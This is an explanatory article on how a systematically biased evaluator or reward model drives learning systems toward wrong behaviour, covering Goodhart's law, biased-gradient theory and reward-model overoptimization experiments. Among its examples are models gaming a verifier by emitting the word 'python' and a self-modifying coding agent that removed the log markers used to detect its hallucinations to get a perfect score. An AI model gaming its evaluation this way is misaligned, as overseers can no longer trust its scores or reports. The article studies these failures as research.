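# Drift Under a Wrong Evaluation Metric: Limiting Updates or Correcting the Evaluator

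## A learning system and a metric that is wrong in one direction

An adaptive system changes its behaviour repeatedly in response to a score. For example, a language model in training produces answers, a program grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-graded answers more likely. A breeding programme ranks animals on an index and breeds from the highest ranked. A company may let one language model rewrite the instructions (the prompt) of another and keep whichever version scores best. The score stands in for something harder to measure, and it is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong in the same direction every time, the system can move steadily toward a poor strategy while the score improves. Drift is this accumulated movement toward what the score favours and away from what the designers want.

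The true objective of a learning system is what its designers want it to do well, whether or not anyone can measure it. The evaluator is the metric, test suite or judge whose scores drive changes to the system. In much language-model training, the evaluator is a reward model, a second model trained on examples of preferences to score outputs. The policy is the system's current way of choosing actions or outputs. An update rule uses the evaluator's scores to produce a new policy, the evaluator scores that policy, and the cycle repeats.

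An evaluator's errors become serious through repetition. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report on automatic prompt rewriting, observes that a biased evaluator gives a wrong number when consulted once, but sends an optimisation loop in the wrong direction. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) simulates an AI tutor that grades a student's answers and uses the grade to set the difficulty of the next exercises. The grader mistakes the student's trouble with language for a failure to grasp the concept, so the tutor moves to easier material. The student does well on it, which reinforces the tutor's low estimate. If the grading error is below a threshold that the paper derives, the simulated student is under-challenged but still progresses. Above that threshold, the student gets stuck and declines.

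The grader's mistake always lowers the estimate, so it is a systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. The JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology treats random error as the total error minus the systematic error, and notes that random error is usually assumed to average zero.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

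*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that explain why a proxy (a metric that stands in for a goal) can fail when it is used as a target. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention breaks its link to the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with goals of its own exploits the metric, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

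*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the regressional variant with a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. To illustrate the causal variant, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to score answers by their length, and choosing answers by those scores yields longer answers that are no better.

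Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it is often mild. Its severity depends largely on how large the rare errors are. Manheim and Garrabrant write the metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise. The candidate with the top score then has a true value below its score, though selecting for high scores still raises the expected true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normal. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, enormous errors are not especially rare, and among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

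### A strategy that is a single number

A small numerical model makes the effect of a systematic error exact. Let a strategy be one number, x. The true loss, which the designers want to be small, is x²/2, so the best strategy is 0. The system starts at −10, where the true loss is 50. The evaluator has the right shape and the wrong centre: its own loss is (x − 5)²/2, which places the optimum at 5. At each step the system closes a tenth of its distance to that point:

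x ← x + 0.1(5 − x)

This is gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a loss by taking small steps downhill, with a step size of 0.1. The distance from x to 5 starts at 15 and shrinks by a tenth with each step, so after t steps x equals 5 − 15 × 0.9ᵗ.

| Step | x | True loss | Evaluator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.00 | 50.00 | 112.50 |
| 5 | −3.86 | 7.44 | 39.23 |
| 10 | −0.23 | 0.03 | 13.68 |
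| 11 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 11.08 |
| 20 | 3.18 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| 30 | 4.36 | 9.52 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 4.92 | 12.12 | 0.00 |
| Limit | 5.00 | 12.50 | 0 |

The error helps for the first ten steps. While x is below 0, moving toward 5 also moves it toward 0, and the wrong target makes each step longer because it is farther away. The true loss falls almost to 0. With a correct evaluator and the same step size, x would be at −3.49 after ten steps and the true loss would be 6.08, so a designer who compared the two evaluators at that point would prefer the wrong one.

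Between steps 10 and 11, x passes the true optimum. Every later update moves x further away from it, and the true loss climbs back toward 12.5 as x settles at 5. The evaluator's loss falls by 19 percent at every step, both before and after the crossing, so nobody could tell from it when x passed the optimum.

The phase after the turn is usually called overoptimization. The working criterion in Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is that the proxy's score rises from one step to the next while independently assessed performance falls. The one-number model meets this criterion from step 11 onward. The score can also rise while performance stays the same. Wahi cites a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision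 at finding defects did not change.

The model is closest to extremal Goodhart, one of the four variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy and the goal improve together in the region the system visits first, but they conflict in the region it is moving toward.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a similar result for a richer system. Their agent chooses randomly between two actions, and one probability of choosing the first action suits the environment best. In each generation the agent produces several variants of itself, keeps the one nearest to the evaluator's target, and then closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Lo and Zhao measure loss by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Close to the optimum, this divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, as x²/2 does. If the target is wrong, the agent's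 loss against it still shrinks exponentially, at the same rate as with a correct target, but the true loss settles at a fixed value above zero. Producing more variants per generation brings the agent to the wrong target sooner but doesn't change where it settles.

In both models the evaluator is wrong about where the optimum lies. An evaluator can also be right about everything it measures and still err in one direction because of what it leaves out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a case from a time limit, using a chain of programs with ten tasks. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. The first update speeds up one task and ruins another, which raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score, the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed, from 10 to 9. After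 five such updates, both scores are 5. The construction has no adversary, and the true score falls from the first update rather than after an early phase of real improvement. The chain proves that such a decline can happen, but not how often an ordinary search would find one.

### What noise adds, and what smaller steps remove

Now suppose the evaluator in the one-number model is also noisy. At each step its target is 5 plus a random draw with mean zero and standard deviation 5, so a single reading can easily place the optimum at 0 or 10. The system now wanders around a resting point instead of settling there. We can describe the outcome by where that point lies and how widely x strays from it.

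The update rule makes x a weighted average of all past targets, with recent ones counting most. Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted moving average and use it to monitor factory processes. With a step size of r, the long-run variance of the average is r/(2 − r) times the variance of its inputs. *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual page for SAS statistical software, uses the square root of this factor to set the width of the control limits. The noise here has a variance of 25, so it contributes a long-run variance of 1.32 to x at step size 0.1 and 0.64 at step size 0.05.

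The resting point is 5 in both cases. The average true loss is half the sum of the squared offset and the variance, which gives 13.16 at the larger step size and 12.82 at the smaller. Systematic error accounts for 12.5 of each figure. Smaller steps can make the loss from random error arbitrarily small, but they don't reduce the loss from systematic error. They also slow all movement, including the useful movement toward the true optimum. Without noise, x passes the true optimum between steps 21 and 22 at step size 0.05.

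Experiments on language models show roughly the same contrast. Many of them use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and scores it 1 or 0. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the question or answer, such as a keyword. They trained small language models on sums of decimal numbers and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier.

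Moderate random faults in the verifier delayed learning but changed the final performance little. A systematic fault that rejected correct answers in one particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was worse. When the verifier passed any answer close enough to the right one, learning stopped at a mediocre level. When it passed any output containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with an invented result, and their accuracy on sums fell to 0.6 percent by the end of training, compared with 85.6 percent with a faultless verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports these figures and finds that, in general, the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

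Random faults are much milder here because they can weaken the training signal without reversing it. They still don't average to zero for every answer, since a mistake in a verdict of 1 or 0 can only raise the reward of a wrong answer or lower that of a correct one. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, at random. Wrong answers then earn a on average and correct ones earn 1 − b, a difference of 1 − a − b. As long as this difference is positive, correct answers still earn more. If 40 percent of verdicts are flipped in each direction, the difference is only 0.2. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of the questions still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, against 75.9 percent without the noise.

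The algebra does not predict the limits of that tolerance. A different model collapsed at a flip rate of 30 percent, where the difference is still 0.4. In another study in the survey, flipping just 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Training runs have finite budgets, so a weak signal may not improve the system enough before the run ends. It is safer to say that random error usually slows learning and sometimes stops it, while systematic error can lead the system toward a different result.

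Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, come closest to reproducing the one-number model in a language model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on school math problems, multiplying every reference answer by 1.25 on problems about percentages, ratios and fractions. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007. Accuracy fell from 67 percent to about 6 percent on the affected problems, and from 77 to 70 percent on the rest. This result was almost guaranteed, because the altered solutions spelled out the extra multiplication and a model that learned them would apply it. But the experiment does show that a training run can look normal, with a loss curve that would please most engineers, while the model learns to give wrong answers.

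### Three questions and three remedies

We can conclude little about real systems from an example with one number and a fixed error. Does a systematic error also accumulate in real systems, or does something usually interrupt it? If it accumulates, can limits on the updates stop it? Would it be better to put the same effort into correcting the evaluator?

Wahi compares defences and finds much the same three kinds of remedy whether a system changes by training, by selection among its outputs or by the rewriting of its prompts. The first limits the updates, either with a step limit, which caps how much a single update may change the system, or with a distance limit, which caps or penalises its total movement from a fixed starting point. The second, evaluator correction, changes the metric, its data or its labels to reduce the systematic error. In the one-number model, it would move the target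 from 5 toward 0. The third is an outside check, which can block updates using evidence of true performance that they do not train on, such as a separate measurement of x²/2 that halts the run at step 11.

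## Why systematic error accumulates instead of averaging out

In the one-number model, an evaluator that places the optimum at 5 instead of 0 brings the system to rest at 5. Much more complicated systems behave the same way. The relevant theory, stochastic approximation, deals with finding a target from unreliable measurements and began with a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro.

Suppose the true loss is flat in some region, so every reading of its slope is error, and the system moves by 0.1 times each reading. If the readings are random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5, they partly cancel, and after 100 steps the system is typically about 5 units from where it started. If every reading is 5, it is 50 units away. After 10,000 steps, the distances are about 50 and 5,000 units. The drift from random error grows with the square root of the number of steps, while drift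 from constant error grows in direct proportion to it.

The true loss usually gets steeper as the system moves away from the true optimum, so it counteracts further drift more strongly. The drift stops where this effect balances the evaluator's error. The main theorems bound how far from the optimum that point can be.

### Gradient descent with a biased gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss in every direction. Computing it over a whole dataset is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard way to train neural networks, estimates it from a small random sample at each step. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, write the estimate as the true gradient plus a bias plus noise that averages to zero. In the one-number model, the true gradient at x is x and the evaluator's gradient is x − 5, so the bias is −5 everywhere.

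They assume that the squared size of the bias is at most m times the squared size of the true gradient, plus a constant ζ². Here m covers errors that fade as the system nears the optimum, and ζ² covers errors that remain there. If ζ² is zero and m is below 1, SGD still reaches the optimum, but more slowly. Engineers who train a model on many machines rely on this when they save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of each gradient. The shortened gradient is consistently wrong, but it still points downhill and shrinks to zero at the true optimum. Similarly, an evaluator that always reported half the true slope would slow the one-number model down, but the model would still settle at 0. So a consistent error causes lasting drift only if it persists at the true optimum.

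When ζ² is above zero, SGD in general reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. Ajalloeian and Stich prove this most sharply for objectives on which the slope cannot vanish while the loss is still above its minimum (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). After T steps of size γ, the expected excess loss is at most

(1 − γμ(1 − m))ᵀ F₀ + ζ² / (2μ(1 − m)) + γLσ² / (2μ(1 − m))

Here F₀ is the excess loss at the start, σ² is the variance of the noise, μ measures how steep the loss must be away from its minimum, and L measures how fast the slope can change. Taking more steps shrinks the F₀ term toward zero, and taking smaller steps shrinks the noise term, but neither reduces the ζ² term.

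In the one-number model, μ and L are both 1, m is 0 and ζ² is 25, so the ζ² term is 12.5, exactly the true loss at which the model settles. With the noisy evaluator and a step size of 0.1, the noise term adds 1.25, giving an upper bound of 13.75, compared with the model's actual average of 13.16. The ζ² term depends on the square of the error, so moving the evaluator's target from 5 to 2.5 would cut that term from 12.5 to about 3.1.

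The formula is much less informative about the early steps. After ten steps, it allows a true loss as high as 29.9, while the model's true loss is 0.03 because the bias helps at first. The theorem shows where the drift ends, but not at which step the model stops improving and starts getting worse.

A better proof could not remove the error floor in general, because SGD stops where the estimated gradient is zero, and there the true gradient must be equal and opposite to the bias. Ajalloeian and Stich also checked the prediction on a ten-variable problem by adding a constant to every gradient. When there was noise, it set the floor unless the bias was large. A small bias changed the final error only when there was no noise. A noisy run can therefore hide a small systematic error until someone reduces the noise.

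The drift can also continue forever. Ajalloeian and Stich take a loss that is curved near 0 and rises with a constant slope of 1 beyond a distance of 1, and they subtract 2 from every gradient. To the right of 1, the measured slope is therefore −1, so a system that starts there moves further right at every step, whatever the step size. The true slope never exceeds 1, so it cannot offset an error of 2. The drift stays within a finite neighbourhood only if the objective becomes steep enough to offset the error. Ajalloeian and Stich leave open whether a modified update rule could prevent this kind of endless drift.

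### Shrinking steps remove the noise and keep the bias

With a constant step size, some noise always remains. The classical remedy is to shrink the steps, but slowly enough that their sum is still infinite, so the system can reach any point. This works against random error. *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (Jiang and Xiao, 2026) gives a worked example of what happens to a constant error.

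The true loss in the example is again x²/2, with its optimum at 0, and the system starts at the optimum. Each reading of the gradient is too high by a constant ε. The step sizes are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, or 1/(t + 2) in general. The first step takes x from 0 to −ε/2, the second takes it to −2ε/3, and after t steps

x = −εt / (t + 1)

The system starts with the best possible strategy, and every update makes it worse. It covers 90 percent of the distance to −ε after nine steps and 99 percent after 99.

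With these step sizes, x is the average of the starting value and all the evaluator's target readings so far. To match the one-number model, let ε be −5, so that the evaluator's target is 5, and add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each reading. After 99 steps x averages 4.95, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. After 9,999 steps it is within about 0.05 of 5. Averaging has made x an excellent estimate of the evaluator's target, but it cannot bring that target closer to 0.

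Jiang and Xiao extend this to a large family of training algorithms, including the popular optimisers Adam and Muon. If the ideal updates pull toward the optimum with a strength of at least μ, and the actual updates have a systematic error of at most ε, the system ends no further than ε/μ from the optimum. In the example, μ is 1 and the system ends exactly ε/μ from it.

Jiang and Xiao's analysis also shows that noise in the gradient can become a systematic error in the update. Some optimisers use only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose that at the true optimum, the estimate of an entry is −1 nine times in ten and +9 once in ten. The estimates average zero, but their signs average −0.8, so the system moves steadily in one direction. Muon does the equivalent for matrices, so the limit they derive on its systematic error includes the variance of the gradient estimate as well as its bias.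 Averaging gradients before transforming them reduces this problem. When they trained a language model with 1.81 billion parameters, heavier averaging gave a lower training loss across the settings they tried.

Real training losses have many minima, and the results so far barely cover such losses. In *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, Tadić and Doucet (2017) allow for any number of minima and saddle points. They split the gradient error into a part that the shrinking steps average out and a bias of size η that remains. For sufficiently smooth objectives, they prove that the system ends within Kηʳ of a stationary point, where the true gradient is zero. K and r depend on the objective, and r lies between 0 and 1.

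The exponent matters because it allows a small bias to cause a much larger displacement. If the true loss is x⁴/4, which is very flat near its minimum, a gradient error of 0.001 moves the resting point to 0.1, a hundred times the error, but the loss there is only 0.000025. Where the loss is this flat, a system can move far from the best strategy with little increase in loss, and Tadić and Doucet accordingly obtain a tighter limit on the loss than on the distance. Their result assumes that the system stays in a bounded region, so it doesn't cover runaway drift. It also doesn't guarantee that the system ends near the stationary point it would have reached with a correct evaluator.

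Only experiments can show whether training large models produces the steady pull these theorems assume. Jiang and Xiao tested this on their language model by measuring whether each update pointed toward the parameters the model had at the end of training. With Muon, and with weight decay (a constant shrinking of the parameters) included, the updates did so for nearly the whole run, except for a short period at the start. This supports the assumption of a consistent pull. But they used the end of the run as the target because the true optimum is unknown, so a model trained on a wrong evaluator could pass the same test.

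### Lo and Zhao's population of agents

The discussion so far has covered a single system with a single source of feedback. Lo and Zhao consider a population of agents, some of which already behave correctly, and add a second source of feedback, real outcomes, which determine whose descendants multiply.

In each generation the environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone. Each agent chooses between action a, which succeeds in one state, and action b, which succeeds in the other. An agent leaves a fixed number of offspring if its action succeeds and none if it fails. Each member of a lineage chooses a with probability f. If a succeeds with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. If its members always chose the action more likely to succeed, the whole lineage would die out the first time the other action succeeded.

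Growth regret is the expected logarithmic growth that a lineage loses per generation by behaving differently from this optimum:

regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is exactly the KL divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's. A regret of 0.08 means the lineage grows about 8 percent less per generation than the best lineage.

Suppose the best behaviour used to be 0.4 and the environment changes so that it is now 0.6. A small adapted lineage already behaves at 0.6 and never changes. Everyone else starts at 0.4 and tries to improve, guided by an evaluator that wrongly places the optimum at 0.7. Each generation of the improving lineage goes through four steps:

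1. Search: the agent generates several variants of its behaviour. Each one closes a random fraction of the gap to 0.7, up to some maximum.
2. Evaluation: the evaluator picks the variant closest to 0.7.
3. Learning: the chosen variant closes a further fixed fraction of the remaining gap.
4. Selection: the real environment produces one of its two states, and the lineages grow or shrink according to how many of their members chose the successful action.

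The wrong target governs search, evaluation and learning. Selection alone depends on the true optimum of 0.6.

The improving lineage starts at a behaviour of 0.4, with a true regret of 0.081. True regret falls to zero as behaviour rises to 0.6, then climbs to 0.023 as behaviour settles at 0.7. Regret measured against the evaluator's target falls from 0.184 to zero without rising. The final true regret is still lower than the initial one because 0.7 is closer to 0.6 than 0.4 is.

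Lo and Zhao's theorem about this process has three parts. The first two describe the improving lineage: its measured regret shrinks as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, but its true regret settles above zero. The third is that the true regret of the whole population goes to zero, because the adapted lineage eventually outgrows the misguided one.

### Why more search makes things worse sooner

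In this model, generating more variants closes more of the gap to 0.7 in each generation. The evaluator has more candidates to choose from, and it picks the one closest to 0.7 rather than the one closest to the right behaviour. The best of several random draws is usually larger than a single draw. For example, one draw between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, and the largest of ten averages 0.91.

The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to the target of 0.7. As in their illustrations, learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap and a single variant closes at most half. The draws are random, so the figures describe a typical path.

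| Variants per generation | Gap to 0.7 left after each generation | Passes 0.6 in generation | Within 0.01 of 0.7 in generation | Final true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (learning only) | 90% | 11 | 33 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 66% | 3 | 9 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 49% | 2 | 5 | 0.023 |

With no variants, the agent follows the one-number model on a different scale and passes the true optimum at the same point, between the tenth and eleventh updates. With ten variants, it reaches its best behaviour much earlier, but there is far less time to notice and stop. Adding variants has diminishing returns, because even an unlimited number would leave 45 percent of the gap after each generation.

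The model places every variant on the way to the wrong target, which could be seen as assuming its conclusion. Real search is more scattered, and some variants would land near 0.6. But the evaluator would still reject those in favour of one nearer 0.7, and a wider search would be more likely to produce such a variant. The assumption that the evaluator's target stays fixed matters more. If the evaluator's error changed direction from one generation to the next, much of the movement would cancel.

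Lo and Zhao's real example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant, which was supposed to stop hallucinating its use of tools, got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the evaluation used to detect the hallucinations. This shows that search can find changes that a flawed evaluation wrongly rewards. But it is a single discovery, so it is no evidence for the smooth, exponential approach in the theorem.

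### How selection repairs the error, and how slowly

The recovery in part three is the only result so far in which a system with a wrong evaluator ends up at the true optimum.

Once the misguided lineage has settled at 0.7, the adapted lineage's log growth rate is higher by 0.023 per generation on average. The misguided lineage's share of the population eventually shrinks at that rate. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the optimum, so the population's regret falls twice as fast, halving about every 15 generations.

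If the evaluator's target is 0.61 instead, the adapted lineage's advantage is 0.0002, and the halving time is about 1,650 generations. A nearly correct evaluator does little harm per generation, but selection takes far longer to remove that evaluator. If a generation were a quarterly software release, the halving time would be about four years for the earlier target and more than 400 years for 0.61.

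These are also long-run rates, which apply only after the adapted lineage has become common. In their simulations with a correct evaluator, Lo and Zhao start that lineage at one agent in 10,000. At that starting share, it would need about 400 generations to match the misguided lineage in size with a target of 0.7, and about 44,000 with a target of 0.61. Until then, the population as a whole mostly follows the evaluator.

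The total loss in population doesn't depend on the size of the evaluator's error. The population eventually consists almost entirely of descendants of the one agent in 10,000 that was right from the start, so it is 10,000 times smaller than it would have been if every agent had been right. This is true whether the wrong target was 0.7 or 0.61, but a larger error causes the loss faster.

Selection is noisy as well as slow. The state that favours action a occurs 60 percent of the time, and in that state the lineage at 0.7 grows faster than the lineage at 0.6. The lineage at 0.6 comes out ahead in the long run only because it gains more in the remaining 40 percent of generations. Its expected lead takes about 90 generations to equal one standard deviation of the random variation in that lead. Against a lineage at 0.61, it takes about 9,600. Someone who compared the lineages at 0.6 and 0.7 over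 a single generation would prefer the wrong one 60 percent of the time, even with perfectly accurate real-world results. Over ten generations, they would still prefer the wrong one about 38 percent of the time.

Recovery also requires a lineage that already has the correct behaviour and is exempt from the evaluator's updates, as the adapted lineage is in the model. Selection only changes the proportions of existing lineages, so if the adapted lineage's share is zero, it stays at zero. Everyone then converges to 0.7, and the population's regret remains at 0.023 indefinitely. Mutation could introduce the missing behaviour, but the model does not include mutation. If the adapted lineage went through the same search and learning as everyone else, it would also drift to 0.7, and selection would have no better-adapted lineage to favour.

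The second condition is that selection responds to real outcomes. Suppose it followed the evaluator instead and rewarded lineages as if action a succeeded 70 percent of the time. The lineage at 0.7 would then have an advantage of about 0.022 per generation, and the correct lineage would halve in size relative to it about every 32 generations. Selection would eliminate the only agents that could have repaired the error. A developer who keeps several versions of a model and discards those with the lowest benchmark scores has the same problem if the benchmark shares the training evaluator's error.

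An ordinary training run usually meets neither condition. It trains one policy rather than a population that includes a correct one, and the evaluator's score is the only feedback that changes that policy. Part two of the theorem then applies, and the system settles at the evaluator's target. Competition between separately developed products comes closer to the conditions for recovery if at least one product is free of the shared error and customers can tell which one works.

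## When a wrong metric does harm and when it does not

A wrong evaluator can still lead a system to the right place if its error is the same everywhere. If the evaluator in the one-number model reported the true loss plus 7, the slope would still be correct, so the system would settle at 0. Wahi makes the same point about best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and a scorer keeps the one with the highest score. Adding a constant to every score never changes which answer is kept.

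The constant can even differ between questions, because many training methods only compare answers to the same question. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common method that has the model write a group of answers to a question and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If a grader scores every history answer too high by the same amount and every physics answer too low by the same amount, the subtraction removes both errors.

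Other errors are harmless if they preserve the ranking a method depends on. Best-of-n needs only the correct order of the answers. Training also needs the correct order of policies by their average score. Suppose one policy always gives answers worth 0.5, while another gives answers worth 0 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The first policy is better on average, by 0.5 to 0.45. An evaluator that squares the true values puts every answer in the right order, but it ranks the second policy higher, with an average of 0.405 to the first policy's 0.25.

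Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy that nobody can exploit must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, according to the summary in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Hardly any real evaluator will meet that condition, so the practical question is how its errors vary among the behaviours that the system can reach.

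### A reward that is partly right

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits a reward into a true part and a spurious part:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the probability that an output is really acceptable, s is the score for a feature irrelevant to acceptability, and α is the weight on the true part. Gans gives an example with α = 0.6 and three possible outputs, labelled A, B and C here.

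| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability q | Spurious score s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At the start, 74.3 percent of outputs are acceptable, and reward and acceptability are positively correlated. A designer who checked the reward on a sample of outputs would therefore probably approve it, even though C has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability.

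Training in this example maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The solution multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans shows that as λ approaches zero, the policy produces only C and acceptance falls to 40 percent. The formula also gives the policy at larger values of λ.

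| Optimisation pressure (1/λ) | Share of C | Average reward | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Acceptance rises at first because training mainly replaces B with A, and the reward ranks those two correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, only A and C remain, and the reward ranks them wrongly. A's reward is 0.14 higher than B's, but C's is only 0.02 higher than A's, so replacing A with C takes about seven times as much pressure as replacing B with A.

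On the same three outputs, best-of-n selection starts to give worse results at a surprisingly small n. The chance that the selected answer is acceptable peaks at 84 percent when n is 4. By n = 19, the selected answer is worse than a single answer picked at random, because C appears in about a third of the batches and is selected whenever it appears.

There is an exact rule for the turning point. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive it for a softened version of best-of-n, and it holds for Gans's training formula too. True performance rises with more pressure as long as true quality and the score have a positive covariance among the outputs that the system currently produces. With Gans's reward, that covariance is

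Cov(q, r) = α Var(q) + (1 − α) Cov(q, s)

If the spurious feature is unrelated to quality, the last term is zero, and the error wastes some of the optimisation but never reverses the improvement. The error does harm only if the feature is correlated with low quality strongly enough for the last term to outweigh the first. This correlation must hold among current outputs, and one measured before training can become out of date because training changes the mix of outputs.

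The size of the error predicts the harm poorly. If α were 0.62 instead of 0.60, the rewards would hardly change, but A's would be slightly higher than C's. The top-ranked output would then be the right one, and acceptance would rise to 90 percent.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring such a curve directly for a real reward model would require people to grade an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this by replacing the human graders with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these judgments to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

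The gold score usually rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b the later decline. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

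Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score would have kept rising.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every proxy size and b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mostly delayed and softened the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

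A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried a KL penalty, a common form of distance limit, like the one in Gans's example. It acted like stopping training early. When policies that had moved the same distance were compared, those trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold score. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings, and other penalties may work differently.

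Distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but the two looked much more similar when plotted against the proxy score. Wahi concludes more generally that a small change can concentrate on an exploit near the starting point, while a large one can move into a region where the evaluator is accurate.

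The biggest limitation is that the labels were correct by definition, so the experiment measures only the errors a proxy makes when it learns from a limited number of correct judgments. Human graders may consistently prefer longer answers or a confident tone. A proxy trained on their judgments would learn that preference too, and more data of the same kind would make it learn the preference more accurately.

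### What more comparisons buy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

This result comes from a simple selection problem in which the true values of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the policy can choose from about 2pM relevant answers that the data cover, and the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies, however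 well someone uses the data.

The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling M adds about 0.7 to it. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 40 percent.

Once the policy moves beyond the useful distance, true performance falls only if the proxy overrates some of the answers that optimisation favours. The theorem does not imply that this happens. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy scores every answer at its expected true value given the data. An answer without data gets an average score, so further optimisation neither improves nor reduces true performance.

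Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. A curve in √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks. The fit was almost as good when random noise changed a third of the labels.

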